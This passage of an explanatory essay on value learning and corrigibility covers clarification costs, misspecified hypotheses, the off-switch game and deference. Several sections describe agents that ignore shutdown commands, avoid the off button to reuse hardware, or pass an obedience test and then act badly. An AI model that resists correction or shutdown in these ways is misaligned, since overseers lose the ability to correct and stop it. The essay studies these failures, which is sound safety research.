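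Askell and Carlsmith want Claude not to undermine legitimate oversight even when it is confident in its own reasoning, so the constitution doesn't rely on uncertainty about human values to keep Claude under human control. This addresses the worry about fully updated deference, in which an agent stops deferring once it thinks it has learned enough. However, training may not reliably produce such a commitment.

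These documents state intentions, and both companies acknowledge that their models can fall short. On the OpenAI Podcast, a researcher from the company's alignment team said the spec "often leads where our models actually are today". Askell and Carlsmith write that Claude's behaviour might not always match the constitution's ideals.

Evidence about actual behaviour is mixed. In Matsnev's tests, GPT-5.1 asked for clarification on 48% of the unclear household tasks but only 11% of the unclear shopping tasks. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that GPT-5.4-mini asked very few questions when they set it to reason for longer. It seemed to use the extra reasoning to improve its answer rather than to check whether it had understood the request. Claude Opus 4.7 did better than most models on AgentAbstain, but still went ahead in some cases where it should have stopped. None of these tests compared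 the same model with and without its developer's written rules, so they can't show how much difference the rules make.

### What asking costs

The right number of questions depends on how much an interruption burdens the user, which varies from person to person. An assistant trained with a fixed penalty of 1 for asking would still ask about the folder when the actual burden on the user was 6, more than the 4.3 that the answer is worth. REVOIR lets the user or developer change the penalty without retraining the model.

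Counting questions can also understate the burden on the user. GPT-5 nano asked a bug reporter one "question" that covered the build process, the exact commands, the configuration and any custom scripts. In one test, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues instead penalize messages by length, with no penalty up to a set number of words and a steadily rising one after that.

Asking more questions doesn't always improve the result, even if the user is patient. When Deng and colleagues varied the maximum number of questions, average success rose from about 15% to more than 21%, then levelled off or fell. They suggest that irrelevant exchanges distract the agent. Vijayvargiya and colleagues saw a similar plateau, and also found that the share of answerable questions fell as the number of questions grew.

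A user who doesn't know the answer causes less trouble by saying so than by guessing. Suppose the group member the assistant asks has a probability q of replying "I don't know", whatever the group wants. The assistant then deletes the files as it would have done anyway, so asking is worth

(1 − q) × 9.3 + q × 5 − 1 = 8.3 − 4.3q.

Asking first is better than deleting at once unless q is above about 77%. For wrong answers, the limit is only about 31%. An assistant should therefore make it easy for users to say "I don't know", and its training should include simulated users who say it.

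Finally, the assistant has to use the answer. *Clarification Is Not Correction* (2026) describes how a model can settle on an interpretation too early, acknowledge the user's correction, and still produce work shaped by its first guess. For example, it might agree to keep the drafts and then write a clean-up plan that does not include keeping them. The user has then been interrupted and still has to check the work. A reward based on the final result could penalise this failure, but a reward for the question alone would not.

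## When the agent's picture of human values is wrong

An assistant can assign probabilities to what people might want, update them correctly and ask every question that seems worth asking, yet still become almost certain of something false. Its probabilities cover only the possibilities its designers gave it. If none of those is true, the evidence shifts its belief towards the one that fits the evidence best.

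### Certainty between two false hypotheses

Suppose an assistant watches how a colleague deals with old files. It considers two hypotheses, that she archives 80% of them or 30%, and starts with even odds. She actually archives 60%.

Each file she archives multiplies the odds in favour of the 80% hypothesis by 0.8/0.3, and each file she doesn't archive multiplies them by 0.2/0.7. The average change in the logarithm of the odds is therefore

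0.6 · ln(0.8/0.3) + 0.4 · ln(0.2/0.7) ≈ 0.087 per file.

Although both hypotheses are false, the expected log-odds after 100 files are about 8.7, or roughly 6,000 to 1 in favor of the 80% hypothesis. After 200 files, they correspond to about 40 million to 1.

Chance affects which hypothesis the evidence favors. If she happens to archive only 50 of the 100 files, the odds are about 800,000 to 1 for the 30% hypothesis. Overall, that hypothesis comes out ahead about a quarter of the time. But in about five cases out of six, the assistant ends up confident in one hypothesis or the other, with odds of at least 70 to 1.

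The assistant updated correctly. Bayes' rule compares the hypotheses with each other but does not test whether any of them fits the data. If the 80% hypothesis were true, the chance that she would archive 60 or fewer of 100 files would be only about four in a million, but the calculation does not use that probability.

This false confidence also stops the assistant from asking questions. In the shared folder example, asking was worthwhile if the chance of an unwanted deletion was above about 2.3%. At odds of 6,000 to 1, the assistant puts that chance below 0.02%.

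An agent's picture of human values can be missing a whole concept. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) describes agents that lose the ability to represent concepts such as consent or harm because those concepts seem redundant for earning reward. The agents then treat people's corrections about these concepts as noise or isolated exceptions. For example, if someone objects to deleting a dead colleague's notes, an assistant with no concept of sentimental value may conclude only that this person's answers are unreliable. The paper presents this as a theoretical category and reports no cases in deployed systems.

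The agent may also be wrong to assume that a person's values can be described by a utility function. *The Specification Trap* (2025) says that assistance games handle uncertainty better than other approaches, but objects that the agent is uncertain only about which utility function a person has, not whether they have one. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A has no utility function, so every hypothesis the agent considers is wrong.

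### Preferences and mistakes

To infer what someone wants from what they do, an agent needs a model of how people turn wants into actions. *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Chan and van der Schaar, 2021) made it practical to learn a distribution over rewards from records of behaviour, including medical records. The method still assumes that the demonstrator chooses better actions more often, according to a fixed formula. If a doctor makes the same mistake every time, the method tends to treat the mistake as something the doctor wants.

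Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked whether an agent could learn both parts at once. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which includes all of the person's skills and biases. Together these produce the person's behaviour:

p(R) = π.

Even if the agent knows the person's policy π completely and can predict everything the person will do, that behaviour doesn't rule out any reward function. For every reward function R, there is a planner that ignores R and produces π. Whatever the agent does, there is some reward function under which it loses at least half of the most it could lose.

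Scientists usually deal with this kind of problem by preferring simpler explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that writes the explanation out, and found that some absurd explanations are about as simple as any can be. Take a colleague who archives every file. The absurd explanations include these:

- She wants nothing and archives out of fixed habit.
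- She values the act of archiving for its own sake and does it perfectly.
- She hates archiving and always does what she hates most.

Each of these explanations needs little more than a description of her behaviour. A sensible explanation might be that she wants to be able to recover drafts but overestimates how often she will need them. This explanation is probably longer because it also has to include how large her bias is and when it appears. Armstrong and Mindermann support this last claim with arguments about the complexity of human biases, but they state it as a conjecture.

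The argument is stronger for a more troubling case. Reversing the signs of both parts of any explanation (p, R) gives (−p, −R), which predicts exactly the same behaviour and is about equally simple. An assistant that adopted the reversed explanation would believe that the colleague wants the opposite of what she actually wants and is consistently bad at getting it. It would then destroy her drafts, believing that this helped her.

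Watching her in more situations would not settle the matter. Asking her would settle it only if the assistant assumed that she is usually sincere, because an answer is also behaviour.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that agents need "normative assumptions", which are beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as a mistake. People must share many of these assumptions, since they often agree about when someone is acting irrationally. The Bradley–Terry model already contains one, that people more often choose what they value more, which rules out the reversed explanation. But an agent's stated confidence depends on this assumption, and no amount of behavioural data can show that it is right.

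### What more data can settle

Data can leave an agent uncertain about the reward even if its model of the person is correct. Suppose archiving is the only good choice for a colleague who wants to keep her drafts, while archiving and deleting are equally good for one who only wants a tidy folder. If the two goals start out equally likely, seeing her archive a file raises the probability that she wants to keep her drafts only to two thirds, even if she never makes mistakes. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves that a single observation can raise a goal's probability only to a limited extent whenever every action that suits that goal also suits another.

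In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022), Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues worked out what remains uncertain about the reward function even with unlimited data. For each kind of data, they identified all the reward functions that would produce the same observations. This ambiguity is harmless if the same actions are best under all of those functions. For example, doubling every reward doesn't change which policy is best.

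The ambiguity can become harmful when the agent moves to a new environment. Suppose a colleague deletes files on a server where half of all deleted files turn out to be recoverable, and she can't tell in advance which ones. Here are two possible rewards for deleting a file:

| | File is recoverable | File is lost | Average on this server | Average if 10% are recoverable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward 1 | +4 | 0 | +2 | +0.4 |
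| Reward 2 | +14 | −10 | +2 | −7.6 |

Her choices on this server depend only on the average, so they would be the same under both rewards. On a server with poor backups, deletion is slightly better than leaving the files alone under one reward and much worse under the other. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that when an action's consequences have different probabilities in the new environment, a reward that fits the demonstrations perfectly can imply any average value for that action. Their proof relies on rewards that depend on what happens after an action, as they do in this example.

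Comparisons can reveal more. If people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, unlimited comparisons between stretches of behaviour of any length determine the reward for every step possible in that environment. Random errors that follow this formula help, because how often people choose each option shows how strongly they prefer it, while perfectly consistent choices show only the order of their preferences. But Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that real data are unlikely to fit such assumptions perfectly.

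Their results suggest collecting data from several environments, since most kinds of data leave similar gaps when all the data come from a single environment. In the example, watching the colleague use both servers would distinguish between the two rewards.

### Deference under a wrong model

The off-switch game gives an uncertain agent a reason to defer, but that reason depends on the agent's model of the person. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that receives an order from a person in each round, sometimes a poor one, and decides whether to follow it. If the robot's model is correct, inferring the person's preferences from the orders and maximising the average reward does at least as well, on average, as always obeying. As the robot learns, it comes to follow only the orders that are best for the person.

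Milli and colleagues then gave the robot an incorrect list of the features that matter to the person. When the list included irrelevant features, the robot obeyed more than it would have with the correct list, and it still did better than if it had always obeyed. When the list left out relevant features, the robot obeyed too little and could do worse than if it had always obeyed.

A robot with too few features may be unable to explain some orders. Suppose it describes three actions by two features, with values (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1). No set of weights makes the middle action better than both of the others, so the robot never follows an order to take it. The person may have a good reason for the order, based on a third feature that the robot doesn't consider.

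Accounting more fully for uncertainty did not always make the robot more reliable. Averaging over all possible preferences keeps useful doubt that a single estimate discards, but it requires extra assumptions, which can be wrong. For example, a wrong belief about how often the person makes mistakes could change the actions of a robot that averaged, but not those of a robot that used a single maximum-likelihood estimate of the person's preferences. The robot with the single estimate was also at least as obedient to the person's first order as any other robot that acts on an estimate of the person's preferences.

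Carey gives a more extreme example, in which the agent represents its uncertainty but the uncertainty cannot affect its choice. The agent can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The risky action is worth either 2 or −50, and the agent can learn which from the person's instructions. But there is a 10% chance that a programmer has typed a plus sign instead of the minus. If so, the agent is just as unsure about θ, but it believes that the risky action is worth either 2 or 54. Both are more than 1, so it takes the risky action whatever the person says.

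In 5% of games, θ is 1 and the faulty agent loses 50, which lowers its average by 2.5. No game can earn more than 2, so the average is negative however well the person plays.

Adding a shutdown command does not help if the agent chooses whether to obey it. If programmers hard-code obedience, the person can order the safe action and shut down any agent that disobeys, for an average of 0.9, but this works only if the agent can't avoid the situation in which the command applies. A large reward for shutting down makes the sound version shut down too. A reward exactly equal to what the agent would have earned by continuing removes its reason to resist, but then any small benefit from avoiding the button, such as reusing its hardware (Carey's example), is enough to make the agent avoid it.

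### Noticing that nothing fits

An agent could look for evidence that all its hypotheses are wrong. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, had a robot arm estimate how well it could explain what a person did. The arm used the formula

P(action) ∝ exp(−c · cost of the action),

where the cost depends on which goal the person has. Most methods fix c in advance. Here the robot estimated c along with the goal. A high c means that the person's actions closely match some goal the robot knows about, and a c near zero for every goal means that none explains them.

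In the file example, when the score gap of the 80% hypothesis is multiplied by c, the predicted rate is σ(c · ln 4), which matches the true rate of 60% when c is about 0.29. The 30% hypothesis fits best when c is zero, which predicts an even split. The assistant can tell from these low values that something is wrong, whereas the ordinary calculation gave it odds of 6,000 to 1 in favor of the 80% hypothesis.

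Bobu and colleagues asked 12 people to guide the robot arm as it carried a cup of coffee. When people kept the cup away from a laptop, a goal the robot's model included, the robot inferred the right goal with high confidence from 10 of the 12 demonstrations. When they kept the cup away from their own bodies, a goal the model could not represent, the robot had low confidence in every goal it considered. But when the person started from a different position, some paths that avoided the person also avoided the laptop, and the robot wrongly inferred with high confidence that the person was protecting the laptop.

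An agent that detects a misfit must also decide what to do next. In a second study, 12 people physically corrected the arm while it moved. When a correction concerned something the robot could not represent, such as the angle of the cup, the robot largely ignored it. This approach made the robot significantly less likely to learn something false, and did no harm when the robot could represent what the correction was about. But ignoring a correction to the cup's angle leaves the cup tilted, and participants did not rate the robot as significantly better at doing the task as they wanted.

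Milli and colleagues chose the opposite response. Their robot obeys the first ten orders and checks how many of them its model can explain. If the model explains too few, the robot keeps obeying. This improved the robot's results when its model was missing features and did not worsen them in the long run when no features were missing.

Carey shows how this check can fail. Suppose the robot's software treats two different actions as the same one. The person always chooses the good version, so the robot predicts every order correctly and passes the test. When it starts acting alone, it performs the bad version every time. If the good version was "shut down", the robot will permanently ignore that command while still passing the test. Ensembles whose members share an error have the same weakness, because in both cases the test relies on the faulty part.

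### More hypotheses, or a minimum of doubt

A wider range of hypotheses would have solved the problem in the file example. Suppose the assistant gives the true rate of 60% a starting probability of one in a thousand and divides the rest between 80% and 30%. After 100 files, the expected log-odds favour 60% over 80% by about 70 to 1. Even a very small starting probability is enough if the assistant sees enough behaviour. Simulations by Milli and colleagues also suggest that including too many features is much safer than including too few.

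Considering a wider range of hypotheses about human values takes more computation. Carey points out that exact reasoning over all possible worlds and values is intractable, so designers have to use approximations that can contain errors. More flexible hypotheses also need more data. Bobu and colleagues add that they make misfit harder to detect, because a flexible model can explain almost any single action. If the agent allows for every possible planner and reward, it runs into the problem that Armstrong and Mindermann described and can infer nothing about what people want from their behaviour.

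Another possibility is to give the assistant a fixed minimum of doubt, such as a 1% probability that all its hypotheses are wrong, which no evidence could reduce. In the folder example, 1% is below the 2.3% needed to justify a question, so an otherwise certain assistant would delete the files without asking. If an unwanted deletion were worth −400 instead of −40, the threshold would fall to about 0.25%, and the assistant would always ask. A fixed minimum thus sensibly keeps questions for cases where a mistake would be very harmful.

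But someone has to choose the minimum, which can't be worked out from the data, and decide how bad an action might be if every hypothesis is wrong. The assistant needs the second figure to compare asking with acting. If the minimum is too high, the assistant never stops asking questions. With a minimum of 3%, an assistant whose group always wants its old files deleted would lose a tenth of the benefit to needless questions, however many years it had worked there.

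### Approval whatever the agent believes

All these remedies make deference depend on the agent's beliefs. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) removes that dependence by splitting the reward into five parts: waiting for human approval, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing the task. The task reward has an upper limit, and the weight on waiting is large enough to outweigh everything the agent could gain by not waiting.

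Nayebi proves that in a one-round off-switch game, the best policy for such an agent is always to propose its action and wait, whatever it believes about the action and however unreliable the person is. In the hotel example, a robot that expected 2% of Alice's answers to be wrong would have booked without asking. Nayebi's agent would wait and accept a refusal, even if she had pressed the wrong button.

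Waiting does not guarantee a good result. Nayebi also proves that an agent can meet the standard conditions for accepting correction and still do more harm than good, because people may approve harmful proposals. His guarantee of benefit requires a vigilant overseer, who stops the agent whenever the evidence suggests that its action would be worse than stopping. Constant requests may make the overseer less vigilant. A trained system would also have to learn the reward for waiting. Nayebi shows that small errors in learning it lead to only a small chance of failure, but developers still have to collect good enough data.

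A less demanding rule, like the one in Claude's constitution, lets the agent act without asking but forbids it to resist correction. Anthropic ranks this rule above the model's broader ethics for now because current models may have mistaken beliefs or flawed values. The rule spares users constant interruptions, but people have to notice a problem in time to stop it. The model must accept correction even when people are wrong.

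Some researchers resist a general rule of obedience because of that last drawback. In *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*, Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026) ask when a machine should refuse an order. They note that machines will sometimes refuse wrongly, so operators should not accept every refusal.

Training may not reliably make an AI system accept correction, but *The Veto Variable* (2026) discusses AI researcher Paul Christiano's argument that rewarding deference and penalising attempts to avoid shutdown could make deference stable. The paper accepts that this is plausible, and says the remaining risk is that deference might not carry over to situations unlike those in training.

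### Whether language models already know enough

Much of the theory above concerns robots with two or three hypotheses or a short list of features. A language model is trained on a vast amount of text about what people value, so it can probably represent a wish to keep a dead colleague's notes. *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that GPT-4's ability to follow directions within moral limits should change people's estimates of how hard it is to specify human values. A designer might no longer need to list possible values, because a program could use a language model to rate how good a described outcome is.

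This argument is a serious reply to the problem of missing concepts, but it does not show that an agent will act on what the model has learned. Critics say that getting the agent to do so was always the harder part. An assistant trained on a reward model can correctly predict that people dislike losing drafts and still delete them if deletion scores higher.

The argument also depends on what "human values" means. A model may accurately predict how people would answer a moral question today, but they might endorse a different answer after more thought, and there is much less evidence about what that answer would be. General knowledge about people also doesn't settle what a particular group wants. Even if a model has learned that most teams prefer to archive old drafts, the team using it may be legally required to delete them.

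A model's judgments can also reflect a narrower range of values than it has learned about. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) compared about 150,000 responses from language models with 95,000 items of human data, using the World Values Survey and a standard psychological theory of values. It found that advanced models share a common core of values and do not reflect the diversity of human values. The study measured the values that models express, so the models may have learned about other values without giving them much weight. But if a designer uses those expressed judgments as the reward, the reward will also lack that diversity.

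People would then need some way to point out what is missing. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, a review of 94 research papers, found that most never define values but use preferences in their place. It also warns that replacing human annotators with synthetic data and AI judges could remove ways for people to contest the values that models learn. In the file example, that would be like letting the assistant generate its own observations from the 80% hypothesis. It would keep growing more confident because it would no longer see the colleague's actual choices, which might contradict the hypothesis.
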